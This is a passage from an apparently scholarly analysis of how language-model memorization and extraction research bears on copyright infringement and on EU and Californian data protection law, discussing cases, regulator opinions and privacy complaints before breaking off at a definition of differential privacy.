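The claimant first has to prove that the defendant copied the work. Witnesses to copying are rare, so claimants usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence. With a language model, finding the work in the training data shows access, and a long verbatim passage is strong evidence of copying. Extraction research helps a court most at this step. A negative control can also help rebut the usual defense of independent creation.

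Copying alone does not prove infringement, since anyone may copy what copyright does not protect. The court therefore filters out the work's ideas, facts, methods, public-domain material and stock elements (*scènes à faire*), an approach best known from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 software case. In 1942 the novelist James M. Cain lost a claim over a film scene in which a couple shelters from a storm in a church, because details such as a prayer followed naturally from the situation. The court then judges whether the defendant's version is substantially similar to whatever expression remains.

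Courts filter out a work's unprotected elements as of the time of the alleged infringement, so the result can change over time. Expression may lose protection once it becomes an industry standard or a convention of its genre, while a fictional character may gain protection as the author develops it. Haviv and colleagues cite *Google v. Oracle* (2021) as an example of lost protection, but it is a weak one because the Supreme Court assumed that copyright protected Oracle's code and excused Google's copying as fair use.

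The amount of expression left after filtering determines how closely another work may resemble the original. A work that consists mostly of facts or functional elements has "thin" protection, only against identical or nearly identical copies. Haviv and colleagues cite fact-heavy news articles and standard product photographs as examples. In *Ets-Hokin v. Skyy Spirits* (2003), a photographer could not stop others from taking similar pictures of the same vodka bottle.

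A novel with developed characters and an elaborate plot has "thick" copyright protection, which extends to retellings in different words. This protection can also cover a character across different stories. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), an appeals court held that Batman's car, the Batmobile, was a protected character even though its design had changed over the decades, and that a man who sold full-size replicas had infringed the copyright.

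The new story in the fifth test case can therefore infringe American copyright without repeating a sentence of the original. Whether it does depends largely on how specific the borrowed material is. Anyone may write about an orphan who attends a school for wizards, but a story in which Harry, Ron and Hermione get past the same magical obstacles to reach the same stone would probably infringe, unless it was fair use.

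### The European test

Courts in the EU look for elements of the work that express the author's own intellectual creation. In the leading case, *Infopaq v DDF* (2009), a Danish media-monitoring company's software captured each search term in a newspaper article along with the five words on either side of it. The European Court of Justice held that 11 consecutive words can amount to a partial reproduction if they meet this test, and left the Danish court to decide whether these did.

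Solicitors Journal's *Read between the lines* illustrates the difference with an 11-word fragment of its own article, which means nothing in isolation, and "To be, or not to be: that is the question", which has only ten words. (Nobody needs permission to copy *Hamlet*, so the line illustrates originality but not infringement.)

In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union refined this test in two disputes over furniture, *Mio* and *konektra*. Its summary, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), explains that a copy infringes if it recognizably reproduces creative elements of the work. Crowell & Moring's *Creativity you can use* points out that those elements can be small. The overall impression the two objects make does not matter, nor does how original the work is.

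The last point conflicts with the American distinction between thin and thick protection. Someone who writes a mostly factual article can object only to near-identical copying in the United States, but could object in the EU to the recognizable reuse of a single original metaphor. The practical difference may be smaller than this suggests, because the European rule also protects only the author's own creative choices, and a factual article contains few of them. Independent creation is also a defense in the EU, but the defendant's object must actually have been created independently, and it is not enough that someone could have had the same idea.

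The Court did not specify who has to recognize the copied elements. Rosati (2025), in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*, notes that an interior designer would recognize different things from a layperson, or from an AI model trained on hundreds of thousands of furniture designs, and predicts "endless chaos for litigants and courts alike". That may be too gloomy, since judges have long made such comparisons without a precise standard. But anyone testing a model's outputs automatically has to choose a similarity score to stand in for the reader, without guidance from the judgment on which reader that should be.

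### Matches that infringe nothing

String matching searches for exact or nearly exact sequences from a known text. It does not filter out material that a court would disregard, so many of its false positives come from such material. In the second test case, for example, a recited Bible chapter or freely copyable licence matches perfectly without infringing copyright. The copyright notices that Llama models reproduced are formulaic and contain hardly any original expression.

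Matches on quoted text need more care. If a recent novel quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and a model outputs the same lines, a test on the novel finds a match, but the novelist did not write those lines and Poe's copyright has expired. By contrast, Toni Morrison wrote the passages of *Beloved* that many websites quote, and copyright can still protect them even if the model learned them from a fan page. As Haviv and colleagues stress, expression loses protection when it becomes generic or functional, not merely when it becomes popular.

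Copyright does not protect facts either, so it does not help the owner of the phone number in the third test case. It also does not help the person falsely accused in the fourth, because the accusation does not copy anyone's expression.

Similar false alarms occur with images. Yarkoni and colleagues (2025) found that image models had memorized both a generic T-shirt mannequin and standardized shop pictures of computer screens. Haviv and colleagues say such pictures are arguably too functional for copyright protection in that context. They say the same of the Getty Images watermark, though trademark law may still protect it.

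They conclude that memorization research systematically overestimates the risk of infringement. That is plausible for random samples of web text, which contain a lot of boilerplate, and for the everyday answers that Aerni and colleagues studied, where many of the longest matches were code. It is much less persuasive for novels. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book, and almost all of that text remains after removing the copyright notice and stock phrases.

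### Infringement that leaves no match

An unauthorized German translation of an English novel may share no long sequence of words with the original, but American law expressly gives the copyright owner exclusive rights over translations. String matching also misses close paraphrase, such as GPT-4.1's retelling of *A Game of Thrones*.

Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this kind of copying with CopyBench, a benchmark based on copyrighted fiction. They tested whether language models copied text literally and whether the models' stories reused events and characters from the books. Literal copying rose from 0.2% in the 8B version of Llama 3 to 10.5% in the 70B version, while non-literal copying more than doubled from 2.3%. The smaller model copied plots more often than wording, so a test limited to exact text would have made it look almost harmless. Training a model to follow instructions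 could reduce literal copying while increasing non-literal copying.

These rates do not measure infringement. An event such as a wedding or a shipwreck may be a stock element, and copyright does not normally protect a character's name by itself. Like string matching, a benchmark that counts shared events and names skips the filtering stage, though it works at a higher level of abstraction. The two rates also use different scoring rules, so the gap between 10.5% and 2.3% is not evidence that one kind of copying is more serious than the other. CopyBench does establish that a model's score for literal copying is a poor guide to how much of a plot it will reuse.

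Image models give clearer examples, because viewers can recognize a character at a glance. Luxi He and colleagues (2024) found that the words "videogame, plumber" were enough to make image models draw Nintendo's Mario. Haviv and colleagues generated pictures of Mario in different poses, styles and scenes, and they believe none of these pictures are in the training data. Nobody owns the idea of a video game plumber, but a picture can infringe if the character is still clearly Mario. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, such pictures count as generalization, like the image of Darth Vader on a bicycle.

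Haviv and colleagues would have researchers evaluate outputs with four questions:

1. Is the output substantially similar to protected expression?
2. Is the similarity literal or non-literal?
3. Does it persist across diverse prompts?
4. Would similar outputs arise without access to the original work?

The third question measures risk more than infringement, because a single copy can infringe even if no other prompt produces it. Knowing about persistence can still help a developer decide which problem to fix first. Researchers have also tried to formalize such judgments about similarity, but their results depend heavily on how they define the protected part of a work.

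### Why 50 tokens is not a legal threshold

Researchers settled on a 50-token threshold to rule out chance matches, but copyright law has no equivalent threshold. The 11-word extract in *Infopaq* is about 15 tokens long, at the usual 0.75 or so words per token, so a 50-token test would miss it.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because more coincidences would count as memorization. A judge can accept a shorter match because other evidence may rule out coincidence. In the Munich case, for example, OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the lyrics.

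Copying can be significant even when it takes only a small share of a book. In *Harper & Row v. The Nation* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed about 300 words of Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, or 0.15% of a manuscript of about 200,000 words. The quotations included the most important part, Ford's account of pardoning Richard Nixon. An extraction study that reports 0.15% coverage does not show whether the model reproduced a book's most valuable page or the page with its copyright notice.

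Long passages can also be harmless if little in them is protected. The 1,024-character passage of web-server code that Aerni and colleagues found in a model's answer is far longer than any passage of lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in the Munich case. But if most of the code follows from what the server has to do, filtering out the unprotected elements may leave nothing to infringe. Quoting 50 tokens in a book review is also often lawful, even when every word is protected.

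### Market substitution

Market substitution occurs when people use an output in place of the original. In American law it matters mainly for fair use, which a court considers once the claimant has shown that the defendant took protected expression. In *Harper & Row*, there was direct evidence of substitution. *Time* magazine had agreed to pay $25,000 to print excerpts from Ford's memoir, and it withheld the final $12,500 after *The Nation* published first.

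An output can also compete with a book without copying any of it. Judge Chhabria suggested in *Kadrey* that AI-generated books could harm authors by flooding the market, even if none of them resembled a particular author's work. Judge Alsup rejected a similar argument in *Bartz*, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Under Chhabria's theory, developers could rely much less on the absence of matching text to defend their training, though the theory would not make the competing books infringing.

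The following examples show how little a match, the taking of protected expression and market substitution depend on one another:

| Output | Match of at least 50 tokens? | Protected expression taken? | Could it replace the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice of a novel | Yes | No | No |
| A chapter of the King James Bible | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opening chapter of a current novel | Yes | Yes | Only for readers who want a sample |
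| Full German translation of a current novel | No | Yes | Yes, for German readers |
| Eleven distinctive words from a news article | No | Possibly, in the EU | Hardly ever |
| Summary of the facts in a news article | No | Usually not | Often |
| A new thriller with its own plot and characters | No | No | Perhaps, for fans of the genre |

News publishers worry most about summaries. Copyright does not protect facts, which are all that many readers want. Reuters' *Setback for Google* (2026) reports that online media have lost traffic as chatbot summaries increasingly replace search results that link to their sites.

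### Answers built from retrieved articles

Chatbots such as Gemini can use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search the web and add text from the pages they find to the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer based on that text. If the answer repeats an article published an hour earlier, it may be a copy in law, but it is not an extraction, because the model cannot have memorized the article.

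At the hearing in *Like Company v Google*, a judge asked Google's lawyers whether they acknowledged the risk of memorization. According to Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News, one of them conceded that statistical systems cannot completely rule it out, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles. Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court to concentrate on answers based on retrieved pages. Memorization makes little difference to those answers, because his test for them does not depend on what the weights contain.

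He starts from the premise that the press publishers' right protects the form in which a publication expresses the news, not the facts it reports. The CJEU press release names two factors. The first is whether the chatbot gained access unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. The second is whether the answer only relates facts or reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, reads the Opinion to mean that either factor can be enough for infringement. A chatbot that bypasses a paywall could therefore infringe even if its answer contains only facts, because the problem lies in the copy it made while producing the answer.

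Szpunar treats making an article available to the public as a separate act. A chatbot generally makes an article available if its answers to questions about the article systematically reuse the form of expression to that extent. The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. A single prompt that produces such an answer would probably not show systematic reuse, so repeated testing matters more here than in an ordinary claim over a single copy.

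Google argued that publishers who leave their articles freely accessible implicitly consent to this use. Szpunar disagreed, partly because Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may become harder to find in search results. Before the Opinion, the Google-funded study *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026) had argued that summaries which paraphrase an article within "very short extracts" fall outside the publishers' right. Rijo reports that Szpunar does not accept paraphrase as a defense in itself but thinks Like Company's own example probably fails. The site had no paywall, and much of Gemini's summary of the dolphin story had no basis in the article.

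Requiring that the reader no longer need the original makes substitution part of the test for copying. The furniture judgment has no such requirement, even though Szpunar proposed a recognizability test in that case too. If the Court follows him, a journalist suing for copyright infringement could win on the basis of one recognizable original sentence, while the newspaper suing under the publishers' right would also have to show that the answer could replace the article. A complete and accurate summary of the facts might infringe neither right, even if it satisfied every reader.

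This makes evidence of what readers do important, but Szpunar's (2026) Opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* contains little of it. In the introduction, he records the publishers' fear that summaries will replace their articles and threaten their viability. Elsewhere he suggests that chatbot answers may complement the press rather than replace it. Schrepel counted 34 points in the Opinion that make claims about the market and found that 18 cite no source. Only one of the 34 cites a figure, the share of searches that end without a click, which comes from a marketing website and is disputed by Google. Even a reliable figure would not show whether readers stayed away because the chatbot had reused an article's wording or because it had told them the facts.

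## When a model or its output counts as personal data

Data protection law may help people whom copyright does not, such as a private person whose phone number a chatbot gives to a stranger, or someone a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime. The law can apply to both the text a model produces and its weights, though regulators agree far more about the text. An answer that names a living person and tells the reader something about them contains personal data. Whether the weights also contain personal data matters because a company has duties toward the people whose data it stores, even if nobody ever reads that data.

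### When information relates to an identifiable person

The GDPR's phrase "any information" covers opinions as well as facts, in any format. The information must also relate to a person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were therefore both personal data.

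The person must be identifiable too, by name or with the help of other information. Under Recital 26, in the GDPR's preamble, this test covers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else to identify the person. In *Breyer* (2016), German government websites had stored visitors' IP addresses without knowing their names. The Court held that the addresses were personal data if the operator had a legal way to identify the visitors with the internet provider's help. A method doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labor. Information that nobody can link to a person by reasonable means is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it.

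By this definition, the novel's opening chapter contains no personal data to the extent that its characters are invented. Neither does the new story about a protected character, unless readers would recognize a living person in it. Anyone may copy the terms of a software licence, but the licence's copyright line often names the programmer, and a model that reproduces the name along with the licence outputs personal data.

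### The European Data Protection Board's test

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such a model is not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case.

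A model designed to provide personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. In other models, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights. The EDPB treats such a model as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone will extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or that a user will obtain such data by prompting it. The test covers accidental regurgitation as well as deliberate attacks.

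An authority has to consider how unusual the training records are, who has access to the model, what other information those people may have, and what an attack would cost. It also has to allow for improving technology and for people who gain access to the model without authorization. A model that anyone can download therefore has to be more resistant to attack than one that only a company's employees can use. A developer can submit the results of attacks on its own model, but these are evidence of resistance only to the attacks it tried.

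The EDPB requires the likelihood of obtaining personal data from a model to be "insignificant" for "any data subject", meaning any person whose data is involved. A model that readily gives out one person's address therefore fails this test even if its average rate of memorization is low, just as a low average across Books3 is a poor guide to how much of *Harry Potter* a model has memorized. But the EDPB gives no figure, and a risk that is tiny for each person can be large for the group. Suppose that a model was trained on a million people's phone numbers, and that one prompt per person has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the right number. Someone who tries all million prompts has about a 63% chance of obtaining at least one correct number. The EDPB's wording leaves it unclear whether such a model passes the test.

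If a model fails the test, the GDPR applies to storing and running it. This does not make the model illegal, but the company needs a lawful ground and must respect people's rights, including the right to object if it relies on legitimate interest. The developer also bears the burden of proof. If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the developer's measures were effective, it may find a breach of the duty of accountability without extracting anyone's data itself.

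If the training was unlawful, authorities can fine the developer, restrict the processing for a time or order it to erase part of the dataset. Where that is not possible, they can order the erasure of the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. What unlawful training means for later use depends on whether personal data is still in the model:

| Is personal data still in the model? | Who uses the model? | Effect of the unlawful training |
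|---|---|---|
| Yes | The developer | It may make the later use unlawful too, and it weighs against a claim of legitimate interest |
| Yes | Another company | That company should have checked the model's origins, for example whether a court or authority had found an infringement |
| No | Either | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, though authorities can still act against the training |

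The Opinion guides national authorities and does not bind courts. National law can also be stricter. For example, the EDPB mentions an Italian rule that bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection law.

### Hamburg's argument that the weights contain no personal data

Five months earlier, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information had taken nearly the opposite view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), concluding that language models store no personal data. On this view, a company has no duties under the GDPR for keeping a model on its server, individuals have no rights over the model itself, and unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of using it. Training and outputs remain subject to the GDPR.

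The argument starts with tokens. In the Commissioner's example, the tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these fragments carries information about a person, and all of them can occur in other words. The weights reflect only how fragments tend to combine. For instance, "ller" may be more probable after "Mü" than "he", which would form "Mühe", the German word for effort, but that difference reflects the German language rather than anyone named Mia Müller.

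This is right about the fragments, but by the same reasoning a printed phone book would contain no personal data, because it consists of letters and digits. The information lies in their arrangement. If a model responds to a person's full name by giving each digit of their phone number a high probability in turn, its weights encode that arrangement. The EDPB accepts that information can relate to a person even when its technical form hides the connection. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the authority in another German state also thinks that numbers encoding data can identify a person.

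The Hamburg Commissioner next argues that training turns texts into general patterns and loses the references to individuals. Nobody can reconstruct the full training data from a model. The weights also differ from an encrypted file because no key restores the original. Denmark's authority had made a similar point in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report, which contains only aggregated results.

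A statistical report that printed one respondent's answers would contain personal data, even if it aggregated everyone else's. A person's privacy depends on whether someone can recover the data about them, not on whether anyone can recover the whole dataset. The experiments on books show that a model can retain a few texts almost completely while reducing most to general patterns. Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI (2025), acknowledges that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data.

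The Hamburg Commissioner's argument also depends on the legal meaning of "relating to". The Court of Justice has applied these words to IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers, exam answers and the strings that record a person's choices about online advertising. According to the Commissioner, all of these serve to point to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, and weights do not. The Commissioner concludes that weights do not relate to anyone, so the means someone might use to identify a person are irrelevant.

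This reading relies heavily on the purpose of information, whereas *Nowak* also accepts a link through content or effect. A phone number recovered from a model has the same content as one in a directory. The reading became harder to defend in September 2025, when the Court held in *EDPS v SRB* that written comments expressing personal opinions relate to their authors, without needing to examine the comments' purpose or effects. But those comments were readable, and the Court has not yet decided whether model weights can relate to a person.

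Finally, the Commissioner doubts that extraction proves storage. Output may match the training data by coincidence, and recovering personal details usually takes a targeted attack. Under *Breyer*, such an attack would not count if it required disproportionate effort or broke the law. The attack on ChatGPT by Nasr and colleagues cost about $200 in queries, but the Commissioner objects that this figure leaves out the researchers' expertise, their time and the nine terabytes of text they checked the results against. Bypassing a chatbot's safeguards might also violate section 202a of the German criminal code, which prohibits gaining access to protected data.

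A model may produce a common name by coincidence, but coincidence is a poor explanation for a ten-digit phone number. The objection about effort is mistaken because obtaining a detail does not require proving where it came from. Researchers needed the nine terabytes to show that the details came from web text, but a stranger who receives a phone number can dial it without that proof. The criminal law may deter attacks on a chatbot, but it seems unlikely to apply to an open-weight model, which the developer invites everyone to download and run. Users can also obtain personal data by accident, as the EDPB notes.

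The Hamburg Commissioner's best argument is still the effort required, since extracting a particular private person's details from a well-protected system may well be impractical. But that effort depends on the model, the safeguards and the date, so the argument supports judging each model separately, not a general rule that language models contain no personal data. The Commissioner also recommends that companies use filters to prevent extraction, which is sensible but would be largely unnecessary if there were never any personal data to extract.

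### Whose means of identification count

The same model may reveal a person's identity to one user but not to another. The Swiss law firm VISCHER therefore proposed, in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), judging a model from the perspective of the people who write the prompts and those who can access the output.

*EDPS v SRB* gives this relative approach some support. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte with codes in place of the names, a technique called pseudonymization. Some commenters complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data.

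According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymized data is not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". The same comments can be personal data for the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which can connect the codes to names, and anonymous for a recipient that cannot. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected the comments, so the Court judged that duty from the SRB's point of view, regardless of whether the recipient, Deloitte, could identify anyone. The case concerned the EU institutions' own data protection regulation, which defines personal data in the same words as the GDPR.

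For AI, the ruling matters most when the training data contained codes instead of names. If a hospital trains a model on coded patient records and another company runs it, a record in the output may be personal data for the hospital, which has the key, but anonymous for the company. The ruling is much less useful to a developer whose model outputs a full name followed by a phone number, because every reader can identify the person without a key. A developer that can identify people in the training data when collecting it also still has data protection duties at that stage, even though later users of the model may be unable to identify them.

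Publishing a model's weights creates a further difficulty because it makes them available to everyone, including people who may hold the information needed to identify individuals. PPC Land's *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers* quotes the Court's remark that pseudonymization has "no bearing" on whether data is personal when it might later go to third parties.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a relative definition of personal data into Article 4(1) of the GDPR. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the proposal as meaning that information would not be personal for an organization that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. A company running someone else's model could then argue more easily that the weights contain no personal data for it, though the change would do little to support the same argument about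 outputs that name people. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) supports a relative definition, arguing that an overly broad one diverts resources from the risks that matter to individuals. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the Commission's text. White reports that the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

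The member states have sided with the regulators. A February 2026 draft dropped the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The Council's October position also leaves it out. It adds wording to clarify pseudonymization, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a change, the existing definition applies as the Court has interpreted it.

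### How a deployed system can fall outside the GDPR

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has turned the EDPB's test into a procedure for developers. According to the CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a developer should first look for signs that its model may have memorized personal data. These include names and exact birth dates in the training set, duplicated or unusual records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and a lack of protections such as differential privacy. A language model trained on unmodified web text shows enough of these signs that its developer must test it with attacks. A developer that finds none of these signs has not thereby proved that its model is anonymous.

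According to the CNIL, a model can contain personal data while the use of a deployed system built on it falls outside the GDPR, a possibility the EDPB's Opinion does not spell out. For the use to fall outside the GDPR, users must have no way to reach or copy the model through the system, and the system's restrictions and filters must make it very unlikely that anyone can extract personal data. The provider must always run attack tests in this case, and the CNIL recommends that it share enough documentation for customers to check its claim that the GDPR does not apply.

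This would considerably help a business that uses a chatbot through a website. It would help the provider less, since the provider still holds a model that is subject to the GDPR. The same model could also have one status on a company's protected server and another as a public download. That result fits a definition of personal data that depends on what people can reasonably do, though it seems odd if one thinks of personal data as something contained in the file.

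Better extraction methods can overturn a finding that a model is anonymous. If someone extracts personal data from the model, the provider has to consider whether this is a data breach. It must notify the CNIL within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk, and tell the people affected if the risk is high. The CNIL avoids some of the unfairness to providers by treating the model's status and the provider's fault as separate matters. It would not necessarily blame a provider that had tested its model properly and could not have foreseen the new method, although in serious cases it may still require the provider to retrain or withdraw the model. Copyright scholars face a similar problem when a new algorithm makes it easy to extract a book from an old model.

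### California's wording

California answered the question about weights by statute. In September 2024 it enacted Assembly Bill 1008, which amended the California Consumer Privacy Act, effective January 2025. The amended act recognizes that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files, encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

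This is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view that storing a model involves no personal data. As written, it is also broader than the EDPB's test, because the words "capable of" set no minimum probability. Taken literally, they would cover a chatbot that repeats a phone number the user has just typed. Researchers had the same problem when they defined extractable text. A more sensible reading is that personal information does not lose its legal protection just because it is stored in an AI system. The amendment addresses how personal information can be stored, and a claimant still has to show that the system holds some.

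In other respects the Californian act is narrower than the GDPR. It applies only to businesses that meet certain thresholds, and it excludes much publicly available information, including what a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made public. The act would probably protect the phone number in the third test case if it came from a leaked customer list, but might not if its owner had posted it on an open website. The GDPR has no such exclusion, so in the EU the number is personal data either way. Whether the weights also contain it in a legally relevant sense depends on how likely the model is to output it.

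### Where memorization scores and privacy come apart

High extraction scores often go to the least private information. Any capable model can state a famous politician's birthday, because thousands of web pages mention it. A private person's number that appeared once in training may be much more sensitive, but a model is far less likely to reproduce it. Both details are too short for the usual extraction test. The birthday may not count as memorization in the technical sense, because the model need not have learned it from any particular document, but it is still personal data as long as the politician is alive.

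A politician's birthday is still personal data under the GDPR even if it is widely known, so the politician can demand that a company correct a wrong date. The GDPR takes publicity into account at a later stage, when it can make it easier for the company to justify using the birthday.

The CNIL warns developers that models tend to memorize both rare and duplicated records first. These warnings are compatible because they reflect different measures of memorization. Duplication makes a text easier to extract, while an unusual record would score high on counterfactual memorization and be vulnerable to membership inference, even if the model never outputs it.

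In one of the CNIL's examples, a model uses air pollution, patients' medical histories and where they live to predict their risk of lung cancer. Few patients in the training data come from certain areas. An attacker who already knows a good deal about one of them could enter those details and use the model's score to work out whether that person has lung cancer. In another example, a model identifies household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the training data had a certain appliance, the model may be noticeably more confident about those homes, which would reveal that their data was in the training set. Both models can disclose something about a person even though they produce no text for a string-matching test to search.

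A developer that wants to know whether its model exposes people therefore has to start by asking whom disclosure would harm and how. The number of matching tokens is a poor measure of that harm. One person's address in a women's shelter would produce far fewer matches than a list of ten thousand politicians' birthdays, but disclosing it could do much more harm.

### False statements about real people

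In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a complaint in Norway that closely resembles the fourth test case. A Norwegian man had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his children and received a 21-year prison sentence. He had never been accused of any crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

The accusation matches no training document, but it is still personal data because it concerns an identified man. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The true details add to the harm by helping readers identify him and making the accusation more believable. noyb argued that a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not satisfy the accuracy requirement. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce had already found such warnings insufficient in a 2024 report, partly because users are likely to take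 the answers as fact.

An earlier noyb complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a much milder error, a public figure's incorrect date of birth. *Generative AI and data protection* reports that OpenAI neither corrected the date nor responded to the request to disclose what data it processed. According to noyb, the company said it could block the date only by blocking all information about the person. Such a block would stop the error, but it would not give the person the accurate answer that the right to rectification entitles them to.

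The two views of the weights lead to different remedies here. The Hamburg Commissioner discusses almost the same situation, in which someone enters their own name into a chatbot and gets false information. That person can demand access, correction and, where applicable, erasure, but only for the chatbot's input and output, so the model can still generate the same falsehood in the next conversation. The EDPB accepts that people may be able to extract inaccurate as well as accurate personal data from a model. If a model repeats the same accusation whenever someone enters the man's name, an authority that follows the EDPB has grounds to treat the problem as one with the model itself. It would be harder to say that the weights contain the accusation if it appeared once in many thousands of answers.

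In the best-known enforcement case, the Italian data protection authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data in March 2023, partly because ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a lawful ground, told people too little about this, failed to report a data breach and lacked adequate age checks. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign and passed the file to the Irish authority, because OpenAI had by then established its European headquarters in Ireland. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. None of the findings depends on whether the model's weights contain personal data, so neither the fine nor OpenAI's challenge to it can settle the disagreement between Hamburg and the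 EDPB.

### Attributes inferred from what a user writes

A model can also produce new personal data about someone who does not appear in its training data. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models comments by 520 Reddit users and asked them to guess attributes such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model, GPT-4, guessed about 85% of the attributes correctly on its first try. One person revealed their city without naming it by complaining about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre Melbourne is known for.

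The model needs general knowledge about Melbourne to guess the city, but no memory of the writer, so removing every trace of the writer from the training data would not prevent the guess. If the company or another user can tell who wrote the comments, the inferred city is personal data, and a wrong guess is inaccurate personal data. California law also covers inferences a business draws about a consumer to create a profile.

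The EDPB's test for anonymity does not address this risk, because it concerns only people whose data was used to train the model. A model could pass the test and still infer a user's religion or health from an ordinary conversation. The EDPB confirms that the GDPR applies to any personal data a company processes after deployment, so it would apply to that use of the model. Even if a model is found to be anonymous, it may not be safe to give it information about people.

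### True facts in the wrong setting

Sharing accurate information can violate someone's privacy, even if many people already know it, when it reaches the wrong person. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown et al., 2022), which the EDPB cites in its Opinion, builds on this point. It uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which information flows properly if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it. For example, a doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with another doctor but not with the patient's employer.

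The message "My sister starts chemotherapy on Monday" contains no name, number or address, so a program that deletes such strings from training data would leave it in. The family may discuss the illness in dozens of messages, all worded differently, so deleting one would not remove the secret. The sister may not have written any of them. Brown and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell whether information is private from its form or from how often it appears. It is also unclear whose data a developer would have to protect, since one person's secret can be spread across many other people's messages.

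People decide what to reveal based on who is listening. A model trained on a family's messages has no reliable record of what one sister agreed to share, and it may answer her employer's questions as readily as her brother's. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend training language models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use.

Their diagnosis is more convincing than this remedy. Newspapers, court records and gossip sites reveal a great deal about people who never agreed to it, so text can be intended for the public and still expose someone. Settings also change, as when a conviction resurfaces years after the sentence. And developers would often have to guess what the writer of a forum post intended. The recommendation would still keep private messages and emails, which would probably do the most harm if regurgitated, out of training data.

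The GDPR's definition of personal data does not depend on these distinctions, so the diagnosis is personal data in both a medical file and a newspaper. Context matters when a company claims a legitimate interest, because the company has to weigh that interest against people's rights and reasonable expectations. The EDPB lists considerations consistent with Brown and colleagues' argument, including where the data came from, what privacy settings applied and whether people knew their information was online.

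The Council's proposed rule on AI would affect this stage without changing the definition. In *AI* (2026), noyb objects that companies could automatically claim an overriding interest when they use personal data for AI, including decades-old chats and social media posts and information about people who were never their customers. The Council's text mentions the right to object, but noyb points out that this right exists anyway. If noyb is right, information about the sister's illness would remain personal data, but she would lose much of the protection that depends on where and to whom her family mentioned it.

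## Mathematical guarantees and the legal standards they are meant to meet

Because a failed attack on a model does not rule out a better one, some researchers have tried to prove that a training or decoding method limits what any attack can achieve. Each proof concerns a quantity that researchers defined, so its value in court depends on how closely that quantity matches a legal standard.

### Differential privacy and the choice of record

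Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what a training procedure produces. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The set S could contain every model that outputs a certain phone number when given the owner's name. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding the record makes such a model at most e times (about 2.7 times) as likely. A smaller ε gives a stricter limit. δ is an extra allowance and must be tiny, because a procedure that published one of its n records at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. *DCS* (2026), which applies the definition to copyright infringement, gives 1/n² as a typical upper limit for δ.

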